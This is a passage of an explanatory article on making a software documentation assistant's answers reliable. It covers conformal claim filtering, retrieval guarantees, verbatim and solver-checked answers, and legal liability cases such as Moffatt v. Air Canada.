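The experts could instead label claims by trying them in Tern 5.2. The guarantee would then be about truth, but the filter would delete many more accurate claims. Suppose two of the eight answers without unsupported claims repeat outdated figures from the guide, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98. These are now the two highest values, so the threshold for a 90% target rises from 0.83 to 0.97. The filter would delete every claim in the answer about restoring the report, including the accurate steps. Because the score measures agreement with the guide, it can't separate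 the guide's errors from its true statements, and the filter can only remove the errors by deleting almost everything.

### An average over questions

A 90% guarantee is an average over all the questions users ask. If a fifth of Tern's questions are about restoring files, the assistant could meet the target even if only 58% of its answers about restoring were free of unsupported claims, as long as 98% of its other answers were (0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%). Cherian and colleagues found this kind of gap in filtered biographies, which were much less likely to be correct for people who probably appeared less often in the model's training text.

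The usual remedy is a separate threshold for each type of question. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that the guarantee then holds within each group, by the same argument as before. This requires more labelling, because each of Tern's five topics needs at least 19 calibration questions for a 95% target. Security makes up only 4% of real questions, so a random sample would need about 475 questions to include 19 on security. The team can avoid this by sampling each topic separately. But it can't keep dividing the questions until each one has its own guarantee, unless it makes strong assumptions or the filter deletes nearly everything.

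The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. Once the team has drawn 19 questions and fixed a threshold, the true rate could be higher or lower. If there are no ties, it has about a 42% chance of being below 90% and about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 999 questions, the true rate would usually be within two points of 90%. So although 19 questions, the minimum for a 95% target, are enough for the theorem to hold, they are too few for a company that will use the same threshold for months.

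### Empty answers

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. If *N* is the share of answers with at least one claim left, and *S* is the share of those with full support, then

success rate = (1 − N) + N × S

An assistant that deleted every answer would have a success rate of 100%. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the filter removed everything from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the user got only a suggestion to try a search engine.

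Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty answers, or answers with too little left to be useful, even though they gave every model a reference text with the information it needed. A documentation assistant also has to find the right page, so it could do worse.

Two studies by the same two researchers measured the downside of filtering claims in systems that search. The more recent, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), tested agents that could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. It used 60 questions from each of three public collections and repeatedly split each set of 60 into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

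| Questions | Target | Answers with any claims left | Full support among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 65.33% |
| | 90% | 51.37% | 84.53% |
| | 95% | 17.23% | 89.14% |
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 81.40% |
| | 90% | 79.60% | 88.82% |
| | 95% | 36.47% | 95.23% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 85.33% |
| | 90% | 74.43% | 89.40% |
| | 95% | 51.20% | 95.56% |

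Out of 100 Natural Questions, the unfiltered agent gave about 65 fully supported answers and 35 with at least one unsupported claim. At the 95% target, it gave about 15 fully supported answers and 2 with an unsupported claim. The filter prevented nearly all the answers with unsupported claims, but it also reduced the number of fully supported answers by about 50. Of the non-empty answers, 11% still contained an unsupported claim. This is consistent with the guarantee because the 95% includes empty answers.

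With 30 calibration questions, the 95% threshold is the highest of the 30 values, so one badly scored claim can raise it enough that filtering removes every claim from most answers. A larger calibration set might give less extreme results. The figures may also be too favourable, because each model labelled the claims in its own answers and could repeat its mistakes.

The earlier study, Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reports a more extreme case. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions at a 95% target, 96.43% of answers counted as fully supported, but only 9.70% had any claims left after filtering, and 71.72% of those were fully supported. At an 85% target, 46.43% of answers had claims left, and 74.34% of those were fully supported. Raising the target to 95% therefore emptied most of the answers that still had claims at 85%,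 without making the rest more reliable.

None of these tests used software documentation. Documentation covers a narrower subject than Wikipedia, and its users repeat many questions, which could make claims easier to score. But having several versions of the same documentation would make scoring harder, because a false claim can closely match an outdated page. A company would have to measure how many claims filtering removes on its own questions, and it should publish the share of empty answers alongside any target.

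### Better scores and adjustable targets

A perfect score would let the filter delete only unsupported claims, but the score in both of Rehman and Yeh's studies was far from perfect. For each passage, it multiplied the passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, then used the highest result. As with other similarity measures, a false claim can score highly if it differs from the page by a single "not". In the agent study, the query could also be one the agent had written, so a passage found with a misguided query could still raise a claim's score.

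Entailment models are a better choice for scoring claims, and they can be small. In Chen and colleagues' tests on biographies, one with 184 million parameters matched or outperformed much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. On mathematics, the language models kept more of the true claims. Larger language models were not consistently better at scoring than smaller ones.

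Cherian and colleagues used software to learn the best way to combine four scores. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, but the filter still deleted most claims on average.

Noh and colleagues argue that setting the threshold from the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each answer makes it too sensitive to one bad score. Their method sorts an answer's claims from highest to lowest score and calculates a running product of the scores. For the question about restoring a report, the products are 0.96, 0.89, 0.71 and 0.29. If the scores were accurate probabilities and the errors were independent, each product would be the chance that all the claims up to that point were true. The software keeps claims until the product falls below a threshold. It again sets this threshold from labelled questions, so the guarantee doesn't require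 accurate scores or independent errors. The team also combines scores from several language models and reports keeping substantially more claims than earlier methods.

A system can also lower the target when a strict one would remove too much of the answer. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering at a 90% target removed nearly all of the reply, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. Their software chooses a target for each question, aims to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports the target with the answer. The reported probabilities matched the measured rates well. Among answers with a reported probability of 70 to 75%, for example, roughly that share contained no false claims.

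Noh and colleagues consider variable targets unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which need a fixed guarantee. For Tern, their suitability would depend on the question. A 63% chance of being right may be good enough for advice on where to find a menu, but not for advice on restoring files. Few users would know what to do with the number, so the company could instead use it to decide which answers go to a person first.

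### Guarantees on passages

The same statistics can apply to the passages an assistant retrieves. According to Chen and colleagues, Conflare sets a similarity threshold so that the retrieved text contains the true answer with a chosen probability, and TRAQ sets thresholds for both the search and the answers. C-RAG instead bounds the risk of errors in generation, according to Rehman and Yeh's earlier study, so it doesn't guarantee that the search has found the right page.

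Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, tested a passage filter on 13 question sets, two of which resemble the work of a documentation assistant. They retrieved ten passages for each question with BM25 and kept those that scored above a threshold that 90% of the correct calibration passages had passed. If the method worked as intended, about 90% of questions should have had at least one passage left.

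On the collection based on IBM's technical support documents, the figure was 93.8%, and the filter made little difference to the answers. On questions about electronics manuals, it was only 82.7%, and the share of answers consistent with the reference fell from 78.4% to 69.2%. The worst result, 61.4%, was on a set of financial questions, where BM25 often left the correct passage out of its top ten, so calibration couldn't take it into account. The team recommends checking the figure before relying on the guarantee, which seems wise for any guide with large tables.

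In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) present software that returns two sets of passages for each claim, one supporting it and one refuting it. If the search has found at least one passage that really supports the claim, the supporting set includes such a passage with probability at least 1 − α. The same guarantee applies to refuting passages.

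One of their examples is the claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain day. Two revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and 40,627, and the software put one in each set. This would be useful for a guide that contradicts itself, because the method would probably return both the page that supports a claim and the page that refutes it.

On 2,000 test claims with a 90% target, the supporting sets included a valid passage 92.1% of the time and the refuting sets 92.9%. But the supporting sets averaged 3.26 passages, and fewer than half of the passages in a typical set supported the claim. These sets are more useful to a support engineer who will read them than to software that must decide whether to send an answer.

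The guarantee also does not hold when the search fails. In a small trial with live searches and generated answers, the search found no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims, many of which were remarks about missing context. The software labelled more than half of the unsupported claims as supported, and it did not abstain on any of the 142 claims that had no evidence for or against them.

### When the questions or the software change

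Exchangeability fails if live questions differ from the calibration set. Tern's makers might calibrate on questions from experienced forum users and then put the assistant inside the program, where beginners ask vaguer questions. Exchangeability also fails if the company changes the model, the search or the scoring, even when the questions stay the same, because the answers or their scores will change.

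To test the effect of changing the model, Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on answers that GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto's study, then applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers without unsupported claims often fell below the target, particularly at strict targets and on mathematics. With one of the models, some entailment scores still met the target by deleting many more true claims, but they did worse with another.

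The same team replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, which a model wrote to resemble its own mistakes. When the calibration set contained no such claims, the success rate dropped sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set restored the success rate but left far more answers empty. Adding too few left the rate below the target. This is a harsh test because the false claims were designed to be convincing, and it doesn't show how large the changes would be in a real support service. But a new release of Tern could have a similar effect if it made many confident, familiar answers false at once.

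Even questions from a single source can differ more than they seem to. Jenkins and Cardei calibrated and tested their method on separate parts of FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles. The target was 90%, but the supporting sets included a valid passage only 83.3% of the time. Shuffling the claims before dividing them raised this to 88.6%, which suggests that claims about the same pages had been grouped together. Tern's makers could make the same mistake by calibrating on January's questions and using the threshold in March, after a new release has changed what people ask.

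The remedy is to recalibrate on a fresh random sample of live questions after every important change. Computing the new threshold takes almost no time, but labelling the answers is slow. If Tern's experts label 100 answers with eight claims each and spend a minute on each claim, the work takes about 13 hours. A judge could do it faster, but the guarantee would then be only that the judge accepts the claims. Until the new labels are ready, the company has no basis for advertising the old 90% guarantee, and it could send questions about restoring or deleting files to its support staff.

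## Limits on what the agent may say, and who answers for its mistakes

A statistical guarantee allows some wrong answers, and it stops holding when the questions or the software change. A company can also make promises that don't depend on an error rate. It can restrict the assistant to text written by people, check answers against formal rules, or accept liability for wrong answers.

### Answers in the guide's own words

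In a verbatim design, the model only chooses which parts of the guide to show, and software copies them. A string match, which takes very little computation, can then confirm without error that every sentence on the screen occurs, character for character, in the saved guide. This check would block the invented claim that Tern moves a replaced file to the recycle bin.

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built such a system for more than 114,000 research papers on language technology and called it "hallucination-free". To test how well models choose the text, they marked the parts that best answered each of 20 search queries, with five passages per query. Compared with these markings, the best model had a word-level F1 score of 53.6 out of 100, and the best large language model scored 48.7. The quoted wording was always right, but the models often selected different text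 from what people would have chosen.

Some of that difference is a matter of taste. For one query, the annotators cut a passage of 4,700 characters to a single sentence of 92, but kept 76% of another passage. Research papers are also harder to search than a user guide, so selection should work better for Tern. Even so, an exact quotation can fail a user in several ways:

| Question from a Tern 5.2 user | Exact quotation | Problem |
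|---|---|---|
| "Can Tern keep backups for 90 days?" | The table row with a maximum of 90 days | The guide is outdated |
| "How long does Tern keep backups?" | "14 days", from the version 4 guide | The page is for another version |
| "How can I look at yesterday's report?" | The steps for restoring a file | The user wanted to look at the file, not replace today's |

Cutting a quotation short can also change its meaning. A sentence about Tern 4 still passes the string match without the words "In Tern 4". Showing whole sections is safer because it keeps conditions and warnings with the text they apply to, but it gives the user more to read.

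Verbatim answers are weakest when the user needs facts from several pages. If a user asks whether they can recover a file from three weeks ago, the assistant can quote the restore page and the retention page, but the user has to combine them to work out that the answer is yes. An administrator will do this easily, but a beginner may not see why the assistant is quoting a page about retention.

Approved answers avoid this problem. Experts write complete replies to common questions, try them in Tern 5.2, and include any warnings. The model only picks one of these replies. It can still pick the wrong one. For example, when a user asks for "the old version" of the program, it might explain how to restore a file. The experts must also recheck the replies after every release. But users often ask about the same few pages, as the Warsaw students did, so a fairly short list could cover much of what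 they need. Tern's makers could start with restoring and deleting files.

### Answers tested by a solver

Limits, permissions and compatibility requirements are often simple enough to write as logic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests answers against such rules. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true at once. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* and a research paper by the service's developers describe it, the process has four steps:

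1. A language model reads a document and translates it into variables and rules.
2. People review the rules and test them on sample questions and answers.
3. When the assistant answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into premises (what the user's situation is) and claims (what the answer asserts).
4. The solver tests whether the claims follow from the premises and the rules.

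Suppose Tern's guide allows administrators to set a retention period of up to 90 days and allows nobody else to change it. In the service's notation, where "=>" means "if the first part is true, so is the second", the rules could be:

```
(=> (and isAdministrator (<= requestedDays 90)) canSetPeriod)
(=> (> requestedDays 90) (not canSetPeriod))
(=> (not isAdministrator) (not canSetPeriod))
```

An administrator asks whether Tern can keep backups for 90 days, and the assistant answers yes. The premises are that isAdministrator is true and requestedDays is 90, and the claim is that canSetPeriod is true. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. The top rule makes this impossible, so the result is "valid". Other answers get other results:

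| Answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can set 120 days." | Invalid | The second rule forbids it |
| "Yes, you can set 90 days," to a user whose role is unknown | Satisfiable | True for an administrator, false for anyone else |
| "Tern encrypts its backups." | No translation | No variable represents encryption |

A "satisfiable" result is particularly useful because the solver also returns one case where the answer is true and one where it is false. The assistant can use the difference between them to ask a clarifying question, such as whether the user is an administrator.

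The "valid" answer is still wrong, because Tern 5.2 allows only 60 days. The solver proves that a claim follows from the rules, and the rules repeat the guide's mistake. Tern's makers could instead write the rules from the program's actual limits, changing 90 to 60. Unlike a check against the guide, the solver would then reject a "yes" to 90 days even while the guide was still wrong, provided the models translated the answer correctly.

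Solvers are most helpful when several conditions interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, who developed the service, gives the example of a park with a low-season price, a discount for older visitors, a processing fee, cheap credits and a tax. A chatbot tells an older visitor that $35.40 isn't enough to get in. Two Claude models accepted this answer, but the solver found that buying 15 credits brings the total down to about $35.34. Tern's retention limit hardly needs a solver, but a table of which releases work with which operating systems might.

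### Where translation into logic fails

AWS acknowledges that the translation step "may contain errors" because language models do it. Suppose the administrator asks for "three months" instead of 90 days. All the models may translate this as 90, although some three-month periods are longer. The solver will then approve the answer, and the service will give the translation a full confidence score, because the score measures only how far the models agree. AWS recommends describing each variable in detail, including its unit and how to convert the phrases users are likely to type.

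The software can also miss exceptions when it turns a policy into rules. One airline's refund policy began with the statement that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operates get no refund, and the software treated this as a rule without exceptions. A later section allowed refunds for passengers who had been denied boarding, so the two rules contradicted each other. Here the solver exposed the contradiction, but a person had to repair it.

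A third kind of failure produces no contradiction because the false claim is never checked. A "valid" result covers only the claims that the models could translate. If the assistant falsely adds that shortening the retention period never deletes existing backups, and no variable represents this, the answer can contain both the false claim and a proven one. The service lists untranslated text separately. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service reports results without blocking anything, so the company's own software has to hold back the answer.

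Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a further check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* and try it on two Texas legal codes. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver compares the two logical versions. A difference shows that something went wrong, but agreement is only evidence of a faithful translation, because a condition dropped in the first translation may be missing from both versions.

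### What "up to 99%" counts

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and an AWS announcement from June 2026 repeats the figure. The nearest published measurement is probably the one An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions)

They tested the service on 563 questions with answers about policy documents, three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed.

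| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

Only 10 of the 1,689 decisions approved an answer that should have failed, so soundness was 99.4%. But a service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and this one approved just 14.9% of the valid answers. Of the approvals it gave, 94.4% were right. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

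The approval rate is deliberately low because An and colleagues consider approving a wrong answer much worse than sending a good one back for revision. Approvals would be more reliable if the assistant were usually right. If only 5% of its answers were wrong and the service's error rates stayed the same, about 99% of approvals would be right, but the service would approve only about 14% of answers.

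The solver had a modest advantage over an ordinary judge. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, approved 55.0% of the valid answers, and 92.7% of its approvals were right. A company that can send most questions to a person might prefer the solver, while one that has to answer them automatically would probably prefer the judge.

On 62 test cases about the airline's refund policy, several hours of human review of the rules raised the share of valid answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and removed both wrong approvals. However, only 18 of the answers should have failed, and the reviewers had used some of the cases while correcting the rules. Longer guides also take more work to review, since a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. Each check adds 5 to 15 seconds on average.

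All these figures come from the service's own developers, and there appears to be no published independent test. Outsiders can't exactly repeat the main experiment because the modified questions aren't public. An and colleagues created most of the faulty answers mechanically, for instance by removing a condition. They acknowledge that real models may make different mistakes.

### Air Canada's chatbot

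None of these methods compensates a user who loses money because of a wrong answer. The best-known case on whether the company must pay is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused, because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page with the correct policy.

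The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the company was responsible for all the information on it. It also rejected the argument about the correct page, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

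Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the decision doesn't settle whether a disclaimer would have worked. Low (2024) asked what the terms were and whether they would have held up against a consumer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among legal academics. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court but still treats the case as a reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools.

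### Google's AI Overviews in Munich and Berlin

The Munich Regional Court's judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), concerns the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. A search for a German publisher and "scam", a word Google had suggested, returned a summary that accused the publisher of subscription traps and linked it to unrelated companies. The summary's top cited source was an article that didn't mention the publisher.

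Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own structure and wording, gave advice, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court prohibited most of the disputed claims. It didn't award damages because the publisher and its subsidiary had sought an injunction.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement by further research doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. It also said that the overview contained no warning that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court was open to requiring Google to check a statement only after a complaint, but the publisher had complained twice. Tech Times' *Google Will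 Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal, so a higher court may reject this reasoning.

Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case about overviews that had named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court held Google wasn't using the trademarks in its own advertising, partly because the text stayed close to the search results and linked every statement to one. The links therefore helped Google in Berlin, though the legal question was different. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated summary as the provider's own could lead providers to restrict too much.

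### What the rulings mean for software help

Tern's makers would struggle to present themselves as a neutral intermediary, because the program, the guide and the assistant are all theirs, whereas Google didn't write the pages it summarised. A separate company whose assistant answers questions about Tern from Tern's guide would have a better claim to be one, at least while its answers stayed close to the guide.

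Suppose an administrator relies on "Yes, you can keep backups for 90 days" and then has to compensate a client for a file that Tern deleted after 60. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, Tern's makers would struggle to blame the assistant. The fact that the answer matched the guide would not help them much either, since the tribunal made no distinction between a chatbot and a static page. The makers had lowered the limit without updating the guide, which looks like a lack of reasonable care. They could still argue that a professional should have tried the setting before promising anything, and a business contract may limit what they owe.

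The Munich ruling is less relevant because it protects companies from false claims about themselves. It doesn't establish that a user can recover damages for bad instructions. It would matter more if Tern's assistant falsely told users that a competitor's program loses files. Cursor's invented login policy is closer to *Moffatt*, though a customer would still have to prove a loss.

Links did not protect the operator in *Moffatt* or in Munich, and neither case tested a clear disclaimer next to the answer. A specific warning, such as "This limit may differ in release 5.2; check Settings before relying on it", tells the user what to check and might make blind reliance less reasonable. A general notice that AI can make mistakes does not do this, and it is hard to reconcile with advertising that tells people they can trust the answers. Whatever the notice says, the company should keep a record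 of each answer and its sources and investigate complaints quickly, as Grünecker also advises.

### Should a company warrant its answers?

A warranty of accuracy is a contractual promise that answers are correct, with a remedy if they aren't. Unlike in the court cases, the user may not have to prove negligence. The main argument for a warranty is that having to pay for mistakes gives the company a reason to prevent them, which it can do by correcting the guide, testing the program and changing the assistant. The user usually can't do any of these. A buyer who can't evaluate an accuracy figure may also learn something from a seller's willingness to pay for mistakes.

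The main argument against making the company pay for users' losses is that a few losses can be enormous. At the audited accuracy of 94.4%, Tern's assistant would give about 1,120 incorrect responses to 20,000 questions a month. Suppose one in 50 of those causes a loss that the user can prove, averaging $200. The company would pay about $4,500 a month, or 22 cents per question, which it could add to the price. But paying for one lost client contract worth $500,000 would cost as much as nine years of those payments.

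An unlimited warranty would also push the company to refuse any risky question, including many its assistant could answer well. Some users would check answers less because they expected compensation, although compensation wouldn't restore the time they lost. A company can also offer a warranty without improving its assistant, as long as it charges enough to cover the claims.

Exclusions and limits on the remedy can make a warranty nearly worthless. A warranty that covers only answers that "accurately reflect the documentation" excludes the 90-day error. If the remedy is limited to a refund of the subscription, the administrator recovers only a small part of the loss.

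A narrow warranty is more defensible. Tern's makers could cover approved answers about restoring files and retention limits in named releases, define "correct" by what the program does, and pay proven losses up to a fixed amount. Their experts can test all of those answers before each release. They can't do the same for everything a model might write, so a warranty on all answers would carry a risk they can't measure well.
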